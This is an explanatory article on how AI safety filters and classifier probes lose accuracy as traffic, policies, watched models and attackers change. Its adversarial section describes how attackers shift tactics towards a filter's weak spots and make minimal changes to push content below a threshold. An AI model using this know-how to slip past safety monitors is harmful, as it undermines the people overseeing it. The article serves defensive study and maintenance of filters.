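# Keeping AI Safety Filters Accurate as Conditions Change: Learned Classifiers, Hand-Written Rules and Their Upkeep

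## What is a learned filter, and how can it go out of date?

A safety filter for an AI model is software that checks what users send to the model, or what the model sends back, and blocks material that the company running it does not allow. Companies add these filters to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because training the model itself to refuse has not been reliable enough. The filters cover material ranging from insults and threats to requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

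Many of these filters are learned filters, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to decide whether to block an input to or output from an AI model, called the watched model. People or other AI systems first label a large set of texts as harmful or harmless. Training then adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers then deploy the classifier with those parameters fixed.

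Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results. A flagged request usually goes to a less capable model. A wrong flag therefore affects the user immediately, while a missed harmful request may hurt someone else. Engineers measure both kinds of error before launch, but the classifier's parameters then stay fixed while almost everything around them changes, so the measurements can become inaccurate.

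### From text to score to decision

The mechanics are easiest to follow in a probe, a small classifier that reads the watched model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Those numbers are the activations. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant:

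z = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 3 gives about 0.95. Training picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability the probe gave to the correct label). For a harmful example, the −log term is about 0.1 if the score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

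A learned filter flags an item if its score is at or above a number called the threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The simplest probe averages its result over all the tokens of a prompt. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer.

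Filters that check an answer as it is being generated need extra care, because a single flag stops the rest of the answer and a long answer offers thousands of chances for a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the probe's output over 16 consecutive tokens during training and used a running average in deployment, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag by itself.

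Larger learned filters take the text as input instead of the activations. Engineers fine-tune a separate language model to score the text, and the filter compares that score with a threshold as before. Some filters produce several scores. For example, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites a Google moderation service that scores text separately for categories such as violence and profanity. An operator can then set a different threshold for each category.

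A rule is a condition that people write and maintain, such as a word list, a text pattern or a logical test. Unlike a learned filter, it is not trained, and it usually doesn't produce a score. For example, the rule "block any output that contains sixteen digits in a row" is meant to stop payment card numbers from leaking. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do, including that it will block a sixteen-digit order number. A hybrid filter uses both rules and at least one learned filter to make its decision. The "constitution" that Anthropic writes for its classifiers guides the production of training examples. Anthropic describes it as a set of rules, but it isn't one in the sense used here, because no program tests a user's message against its clauses.

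### Where filters sit

An input filter checks the user's text and can stop a request before the watched model produces anything. An output filter checks the response, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes an earlier generation of Anthropic's system that used both filters side by side. Cunningham and colleagues later moved to a classifier that judges the whole exchange, meaning the user's input together with the watched model's response, since some answers only make sense next to the question.

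Probes are attractive because they add almost no computation: they sit inside the watched model and use activations it has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly 8 billion.

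A filter's position also determines what it depends on. Changes in how users write can affect both input and output filters, while changes in how the monitored model writes can also affect output filters. A probe depends on the internal numbers of one version of one model.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a filter's errors. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either, so every choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed harm and blocked users. The operating point is the pair of rates at the deployed threshold.

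Developers commonly fix the false-positive rate and accept the true-positive rate that results. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The earlier pair of input and output filters then refused 0.073% of Anthropic's production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. A change in either the filter or the traffic can therefore move the operating point.

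Researchers often prefer AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. If three harmless items score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two harmful ones score 0.3 and 0.7, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag one of the two harmful items and none of the harmless ones.

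If every score rises by 0.2, the ranking is the same and AUROC is still 5/6, but the filter at the same threshold flags both harmful items and one of the three harmless ones. A good AUROC is evidence that some threshold would work well, but not that the one in use does. Shire and Kim (2026) base their study of probes, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, on this difference.

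Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, and it is tiny for most serious harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that such estimates are sensitive to small differences in measurement.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day and, at that prevalence, 100 of them are harmful. Its filter has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Then the traffic changes, and the false-positive rate doubles while the true-positive rate stays the same.

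| Per day, 1,000,000 exchanges | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Share of harmless exchanges that pass | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last row hardly changes, so someone watching only a summary figure based on it would not notice a problem. Yet a thousand more people a day get an undeserved refusal, and a team that reviews every flag has nearly twice the work for the same 95 finds. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a filter that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, which is more accurate than the filter in either column.

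The share of flags that are correct is the filter's precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (prevalence × true-positive rate) / (prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

When prevalence is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is also very small. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls ignoring the effect of prevalence on precision the base-rate fallacy. People commit it when they hear that a filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and conclude that a flag is probably right. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

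The rates in the example are close to real ones. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. The earlier system of Sharma and colleagues refused 0.38%, or 3,800 in a million. Neither figure measures how many of the flags were correct, but harmful queries are so rare that most of the flags could easily be false.

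### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a filter was built on and the data it now receives. Statisticians describe it with two variables: x for the item (a prompt, a response, a set of activations) and y for its correct label, harmful or harmless. Then p(x) is how common each kind of item is, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(y|x) is the probability that an item has a given label. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, start from Bayes' rule, which ties them together:

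p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) / p(x)

Any of the parts can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, sets out the three standard cases by what moves and what stays:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept drift: p(y|x) changes, even if p(x) stays the same.

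Gama and colleagues illustrate covariate shift, label shift and concept drift with a reader who wants news about apartments but not about holiday homes. In covariate shift, a new editor changes the style of the articles, but the same topics still matter to the reader. In label shift, a crisis brings more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes, each written as before. In concept drift, the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, so articles that used to be relevant no longer are.

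Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, which is an example of covariate shift in an AI filter. When users submit more long documents, a larger share of prompts falls where the probe had few or no training examples. But p(y|x) stays the same, because whether a given prompt is an attempt at a cyberattack does not depend on how many long documents other users submit.

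Suppose label shift doubles the number of harmful exchanges in the daily traffic above from 100 to 200, while harmful exchanges still resemble earlier harmful ones and harmless exchanges still resemble earlier harmless ones. The share of harmful exchanges the filter catches and the share of harmless ones it flags stay the same. It now catches 190 harmful exchanges and misses 10, still with about 1,000 false flags. Precision rises from 8.7% to about 16%, even though the filter misses twice as many harmful exchanges as before. By Bayes' rule, a score that corresponded to a 10% probability of harm at the old prevalence corresponds to about 18% at the new one.

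A change of policy produces concept drift. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The correct label for a question about a lab result changed from "block" to "allow", even if the wording stayed the same. If the company had changed the policy without updating the classifier, every such question would have become a false positive. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. Not all of that reduction is due to concept drift, since Anthropic also says the new classifier distinguishes benign from dual-use questions more finely.

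Concept drift is also the hardest of the three to notice. Gama and colleagues point out that it can happen without any change in the inputs, so a deployer who compares last month's prompts with this month's may find no difference and needs fresh labels to detect it.

Researchers define concept drift differently. Gama and colleagues call a change in p(x) "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real concept drift," while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of x and y. The narrower sense, a change in p(y|x), is more useful for filters because only that change makes the old labels wrong.

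### What changes under a deployed filter

Four things can change once a filter is in service: ordinary traffic, adversaries' tactics, the watched model and the policy.

Ordinary traffic changes without anyone meaning harm, such as when a product reaches a new country or customers start pasting in whole contracts instead of typing a sentence. This usually results in covariate shift. There is often some label shift too, because new users send harmful requests at a different rate.

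Adversaries change their tactics because of the filter. In *DriftGuard*, a study of toxicity moderation, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that users adopt coded language, shift their targets and strategically evade enforcement. In the notation above, p(x|y) for the harmful class shifts towards items that the filter scores low. Ordinary drift is not directed at the filter's weaknesses, so by chance it may do little damage to accuracy.

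The monitored model changes when its developer releases a new version. For a probe, this changes the input x itself, because the same prompt now produces different activations. Shire and Kim consider a case where the deployer did not schedule the update. The policy changes only when the deployer decides to change it, so engineers have a date to work towards.

These changes also differ in timing. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden change, incremental change through many small steps, gradual change in which old and new alternate for a while, and conditions that return after an absence. A model replacement is sudden, slang mostly changes incrementally, and homework questions return with the school term. They distinguish all of these from an outlier, a one-off deviation that requires no adaptation, such as a joke prompt that thousands of people try on a single afternoon.

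## Why do a filter's errors rise when ordinary traffic changes?

Longer documents, new subjects and unfamiliar dialects can make a filter less accurate. How much accuracy it loses depends on which features of the text it learned to use.

### Learned cues and extrapolation

Training rewards any feature of a text that predicts its label, including features that accompany the harm but aren't part of it. If all the harmful examples come from one forum and all the harmless ones from another, the way people write on each forum may predict the label about as well as the content does, and the classifier will probably use both. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in a widely used training set were labelled "harmless", so a filter can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points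 to a similar problem in output filters, whose verdict should depend on the response but can depend on features of the prompt that co-occur with unsafe examples.

Accidental cues keep working as long as new data come from the same source. Engineers often test a filter on examples held back from its training set, which contain the same accidental cues, so the test doesn't reveal that the filter relies on them. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry to a competition that included safety classification, reports a classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the shifted test data.

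When an input resembles nothing in the training set, the classifier still scores it by extending the pattern it fitted to other inputs. For example, the linear probe from the previous section, z = w·x + b, with b = 0, might give a familiar prompt z = 3, which is a score of 0.95. An unfamiliar prompt whose activations are all twice as large would then get z = 6, which is a score of 0.998. The probe is more confident about the unfamiliar prompt, even though its training set had no labelled examples near it.

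Larger networks can do the same. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an input that keeps being scaled up eventually stays in one region. From there z usually keeps rising or falling, as it does in the probe.

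There is evidence that such confident mistakes are not the usual outcome. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often converge on a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. That guess would be 0.5 for a filter trained on data that is half harmful, and 0.01 if only 1% of the data is harmful. This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' result, which is about inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, because real prompts may never get that far. A constant guess is less alarming than a confident mistake, but the filter still isn't useful if it gives harmful and harmless items nearly the same score. It will flag almost all unfamiliar items or almost none of them, depending on the threshold.

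### A self-harm filter trained on Reddit posts

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a filter that lost much of its accuracy this way. Zhang and Ren trained it to detect text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, using 40,000 Reddit posts. The harmful examples came from a forum called SuicideWatch and the harmless ones from a forum called teenagers. The filter did well on the 10% of posts they set aside for testing, but badly on text from AI systems in use.

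They proposed two explanations: that language models write differently from people, and that people use the models for a far wider range of subjects than the two forums cover. They report five experiments, which were a test on deployment data, a rewriting test, a check that the rewriting preserved meaning, and two rounds of retraining.

Five annotators labelled each item for the deployment test, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items all five agreed on. One benchmark had 20,000 items from internal chatbot logs, with both user prompts and model responses.

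| Data and filter | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit test posts, original filter | 98.13% | 96.03% | 1.77% | 97.15% |
| Same posts after machine rewriting, original filter | 97.31% | 69.85% | 1.87% | 84.23% |
| Chatbot logs, original filter | 30.19% | 35.96% | 0.37% | 99.35% |
| Chatbot logs, retrained with three classes | 82.18% | 93.26% | 0.09% | 99.88% |
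| Chatbot logs, retrained with two classes | 75.22% | 95.51% | 0.14% | 99.84% |

The original filter's accuracy was higher on the logs than on Reddit, even though it missed almost two thirds of the harmful items. On a second benchmark, of 6,000 entries from an AI development platform, recall was 0% on background passages, 12.5% on questions and 62.5% on answers. Those figures are based on very few harmful items, as the published rates for questions are consistent with a total of eight.

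The filter's false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, although Zhang and Ren describe it as almost unusable because of false refusals. The published rates imply that the logs held 89 harmful items, and that the filter caught 32 of them and flagged 74 harmless ones. If it had kept its Reddit error rates, it would have caught about 85 harmful items and flagged about 350 harmless ones, for a precision of roughly 20%, lower than the 30% it achieved. About half of the Reddit test posts were harmful, compared with fewer than one in 200 log items, and this difference is enough to explain the fall in precision but not the fall in recall.

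Zhang and Ren tested the explanation about machine-written text by running the Reddit test posts through a paraphrasing model and giving the results to the original filter. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 against their original posts on cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts' numerical representations point in the same direction. Zhang and Ren conclude that the meaning stayed the same and the style caused the errors. That is probably too strong, because the paraphrase drops whole sentences in both of the pairs they print, and some of the missed posts may have lost the content that made them harmful. A paraphraser's output also differs from a chatbot's answer to a question.

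To test the explanation about subject range, the researchers ran the original filter over the logs, had people check what it flagged, and used some of the false positives as a third, "neutral" class. Retraining with all three classes raised recall on the logs from 36% to 93%. In the last experiment, they dropped the posts from the teenagers forum and trained on only self-harm posts and false positives from the logs, which gave slightly higher recall but lower precision.

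The retrained filters caught more harm even though the new examples were all harmless. A likely reason is that the original filter only had to tell two forums apart, while the retrained ones had to learn what separates self-harm from everything else people discuss with a chatbot. However, the logs contain both new subjects and machine-written text, so retraining on them doesn't show which of the two explains the change. Zhang and Ren also don't say whether they kept the benchmark items out of the pool that supplied the new training examples, and any overlap would inflate the retrained filters' scores.

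### Length, subject and language

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and a similar problem appears in a filter with no trained parameters. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard, which stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and scores a new prompt by the labels of the stored prompts it most resembles. It makes this comparison twice, once using a language model's activations at the last token and once using the output of a small separate text encoder.

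When all the stored prompts were short (up to 256 tokens), the activation comparison worked moderately well on short prompts but badly on prompts over 1,000 tokens. On a content-safety benchmark, its AUROC fell from 0.777 on short prompts to 0.587 on long ones with Qwen3.5-4B, and from 0.706 to 0.521, close to chance, with Gemma-4-E4B. The text encoder still scored 0.811 and 0.758 on the same long prompts.

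Ronchetti traces the problem to three causes. Activations at the last token shift systematically as a prompt gets longer, a harmful passage is diluted when a single list of numbers represents thousands of tokens, and the text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. On the safety benchmark, the 256-token limit did no harm and probably helped, because the harmful subject appeared throughout the prompts and the encoder always compared short texts with each other. On a second benchmark, where the filter had to judge whether a passage supported an answer, the limit cut off the question and the answer in every long input. The encoder was near chance on that task at every length, and the activation comparison's score fell from about 0.99 on short inputs to below 0.6 on long ones.

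The repairs give some idea of how much each cause matters. Adding a separate store of long examples raised the activation comparison's average AUROC on long safety prompts from 0.554 to 0.722, so much of the loss came from comparing long prompts with short ones. Scoring the prompt every 256 tokens, which reduces dilution, raised it further to 0.828. The evidence comes from two small models and at most 300 prompts in each length group. Ronchetti reports AUROC and sets no threshold, so these results don't show how many more users would be wrongly refused.

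A general filter may misread specialist vocabulary. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, and a request to conceal one may be a request for help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 finance, medical and legal items around such terms. They took technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them, and labelled the results by agreement among three other language models. Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no experts checked the medical or legal ones.

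The study reports F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table compares each filter's average F1 on six public prompt benchmarks with its F1 on the specialist prompts.

| Filter | Public benchmarks | Specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard without specialist training data | 85.1% | 85.3% |
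| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 93.3% |

The change of subject did not hurt every filter. WildGuard scored about the same on the public and specialist tests. Llama-Guard3 did worse on specialist prompts than on public ones, but better on specialist responses (84.2%) than on public responses (66.8%). The near-zero scores may also be due to differences in policy more than to unfamiliar words. The specialist test counts fraud and unqualified professional advice as harmful, while some of the general moderation tools that Choi and colleagues tested were built mainly to find abusive language.

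The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since they differ only in whether the training data included specialist examples. Those examples added 8 points of F1 on prompts but less than 1 point on responses. The gain on prompts may overstate the benefit, because the same process produced the training and test prompts, so ExpGuard could have learned GPT-4o's style along with the terminology.

Language had a larger effect in a study from Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a single sentence. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LionGuard 2, a small classifier, on the output of a commercial text encoder, using 26,207 texts, mostly comments from local forums. On a test in Singlish, the local form of English, it reached an F1 of 88.1%, compared with 69.6% for Amazon's filter, 64.0% for OpenAI's and 62.5% for Google's. On the Tamil version, OpenAI's filter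 fell to 7.4%, and LionGuard 2 reached 66.6%, below Google's 73.4%.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same architecture on different data. Local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, public English datasets alone gave 45.3%, and the two together gave 81.5%. When they added machine translations of the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, F1 on the Tamil test dropped to 23.1%. They suspect that the translation model softened toxic remarks or missed their context, which would leave harmless sentences labelled as harmful.

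### Correcting for a new prevalence

When only the prevalence has changed, developers can correct the filter's scores without retraining it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical tests, notes that this label shift often arises because developers over-represent a rare class in the training data. Zhang and Ren did this by training on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts.

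The correction is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). In this form, Bayes' rule is:

odds of harm given x = [p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless)] × prior odds

The prior odds are the prevalence written as odds. Under label shift the ratio in brackets stays the same and only the prior odds change, so:

live odds = model's odds × (live prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a filter trained on data in which half the items are harmful gives an item a score of 0.99, and in live traffic 1 item in 10,000 is harmful.

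1. The model's odds are 0.99/0.01 = 99.
2. The training prior odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1.
3. The live prior odds are 0.0001/0.9999 = 1/9,999.
4. The live odds are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1%.

An item would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being harmful. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. If an operator sets the threshold to produce a chosen false-positive rate on live traffic, the filter flags the same items with or without the correction. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to estimate how many flagged items in a review queue are harmful.

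The formula assumes that p(x|y) stays the same, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) includes this condition in its definition of the problem. The condition failed in the self-harm study. Recall fell from 96% to 36%, so harmful items in the logs must have looked different from harmful posts on Reddit. Adjusting the scores for prevalence would not have moved those harmful items above the harmless ones that outranked them.

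The scores also have to be accurate probabilities on data like the training set, meaning that 99% of such items scored 0.99 are harmful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size when prevalence changes. If the item above should have scored 0.95 instead of 0.99, its probability of being harmful in live traffic is about 0.2% instead of 1%. A reviewer who expects 10 harmful items in 1,000 such flags would find about 2.

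Finally, someone has to know the live prevalence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data, again assuming that p(x|y) has not changed. An older method, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) covers, starts from the share of items flagged and adjusts it with the error rates measured on training data:

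prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make this estimate very inaccurate. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 daily exchanges are harmful and the true-positive rate is 95%. If the filter's false-positive rate is 0.11% but the operator assumes 0.1%, the filter flags about 1,195 exchanges and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.02%, twice the true value.

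### When a change does no harm

Covariate shift, a change only in the mix of inputs, can be easy to detect without reducing a classifier's accuracy. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that the correct probabilities for any given input stay the same, so a classifier that had learned them exactly would need no adjustment. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* adds that a flexible model may have learned the true relationship well enough to work on the new inputs, while a model restricted to a straight line may fit the old inputs and miss the new ones.

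Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless short messages and 0.5% of harmless long documents, and long documents grow from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic. Its overall false-positive rate rises from 0.14% to 0.22%. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of both short messages and long documents, the rate would not change. A statistical test that compares old prompts with new ones would detect the same shift in both cases.

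The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of how much worse the filter performs. On the benchmark that checked answers against passages, Ronchetti measured how closely the activations of new harmless inputs matched those of the stored ones (1 is a perfect match). For Qwen3.5-4B, the match was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. The medium inputs had shifted most, but the filter ranked them more accurately than the long ones, with an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.598.

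Tan and colleagues tested the effect of typing errors by making five copies of each Singlish test sentence and adding random misspellings and changes to capitals and punctuation. F1 fell from 87.1% to 85.6% for LionGuard 2 and from 64.0% to 52.2% for OpenAI's filter, but rose from 58.4% to 64.2% for the older LionGuard 1.

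## What changes when people try to get past the filter?

People who want a harmful answer notice what the filter blocks and try something else, so their requests move towards the filter's errors, and move again after each update. Ordinary users' requests also change, as when they write longer documents or switch languages, but for reasons unrelated to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that learning methods built for ordinary drift let the data change over time but don't let that change depend on the classifier. Attackers also share tactics that work, and other people can use them without knowing why they succeed, so the mix of attacks can change much faster than any one attacker learns.

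Suppose attackers have two tactics, A and B. The filter catches 95% of attempts that use A and 40% of attempts that use B. At launch 90% of attempts use A, and a few weeks later 90% use B.

| Per 1,000 harmful attempts | 90% use A | 90% use B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, tactic A | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 |
| Caught, tactic B | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
| Caught in total | 895 (89.5%) | 455 (45.5%) |
| Missed | 105 | 545 |

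The filter misses five times as much harm, although nobody has changed it and it works as well against each tactic as before. If engineers repeated the launch test, they would get 89.5% again. The number of correct flags falls by almost half, which someone reading a dashboard could mistake for a fall in attacks. Correcting the scores for a new prevalence wouldn't help, because what harmful items look like, p(x|harmful), has changed, rather than how common they are.

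### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this situation as a game between Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and measuring some features of a message may also count against it. Adversary gains when a harmful message gets through, but each change it makes to the message counts against it. Adversary has no control over harmless messages.

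Their Classifier starts with naive Bayes, a simple method that was then standard for spam. It treats the features of a message (such as its words) as independent and adds up the evidence from each:

log odds of spam = log prior odds + Σ log [p(xᵢ|spam) / p(xᵢ|legitimate)]

The filter flags a message if this total is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Adversary looks for the changes that bring the total down to the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of getting the message through. For example, suppose a message is 2 points over the threshold, each change removes half a point and loses Adversary 1 unit, and getting through is worth 20 units. Four changes are enough, so Adversary loses 4 units to gain 20. If the message were 12 points over, it would need 24 changes, and Adversary would leave it as it is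 because the loss would be greater than the gain.

A filter trained on past data is a poor reply to this opponent because its estimate of p(x|spam) describes messages as they were before anyone changed them. The better reply uses the distribution after the changes:

p(x′|spam, after changes) = sum of p(x|spam) over every x that Adversary would send as x′

The sum includes x′ if Adversary would leave it unchanged. If 0.1% of past spam looked like x′, and the easiest changes would turn another 5% of spam into x′, the filter should assume that 5.1% of spam will look like x′. A message that looked innocent in the training data then becomes suspicious, because disguised spam would look the same.

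Dalvi and colleagues tested both replies on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages, under three assumptions about the spammer's penalty for changing a message. The table shows how many spam messages got through when Classifier's penalty for blocking a legitimate email was ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

| Assumption | Standard filter | Filter that anticipates Adversary |
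|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not applicable |
| Every change costs the same | 481 | 93 |
| Longer changes cost more | 477 | 94 |
| Changes must keep the meaning | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it in the worst case. It wrongly blocked two legitimate emails in every row, while the anticipating filter blocked at most one. Dalvi and colleagues explain that Adversary rarely sends spam unaltered, so the anticipating filter can let through legitimate emails that resemble unaltered spam.

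The recovery is impressive but depends on favourable assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and Adversary also knows the filter's parameters but assumes Classifier isn't expecting any changes. Classifier can therefore work out exactly what Adversary will do. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this against linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data, so keeping a filter's parameters secret is not a complete defence.

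When Dalvi and colleagues let the filter and Adversary take turns, the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values. Features that Adversary had exploited became signs of spam after retraining, so Adversary dropped them. After the next retraining, the filter no longer treated them as suspicious, and Adversary could use them again. This was a simulation with a simplified opponent, but the result is a reason to keep old attacks in the training data after they disappear from the traffic.

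### Malware detectors tested on later data

Malware samples are a dated record of what real adversaries produced. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used them to investigate why published Android malware detectors scored so well, with an F1 of up to 0.99. It tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

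Researchers usually tested such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled the apps, divided them into ten parts, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training set. Once deployed, a detector also encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury and colleagues compared random splits with splits by time, keeping malware at 10% of both the training and the test data.

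| Test design | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Detecting malware older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third design inflates the score because a detector can learn to tell how old an app is. For example, if the malicious apps are older, any app that uses a recent Android function is probably harmless.

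An unrealistically high share of malicious apps can completely hide a classifier's poor performance on newer apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the training and test apps malicious, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though both were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. With so few harmless apps in the test, false positives can hardly lower precision.

They proposed three conditions for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item, harmful and harmless items must come from the same period, and the test data must have a realistic prevalence. They also defined a summary measure, the area under time (AUT), which averages a score f over N consecutive periods:

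AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over the 24 test months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning detector. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 of the three in the original publications but the lowest AUT in this test. DREBIN beat the deep learning detector for the first few months and then fell behind, so the better choice depended on how soon an operator could retrain.

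Later work has complicated these results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that both met the three conditions and covered 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored higher on one than on the other. The datasets differed in how their makers dated the apps, which app stores they used, and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware (15 in one, 4 in the other). Chow and colleagues also found that a single split between training and test periods can produce a good score by luck, and that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations. Industrial partners told them that malware still circulates years after it first appears, so an app's creation date may not show when a detector would encounter it.

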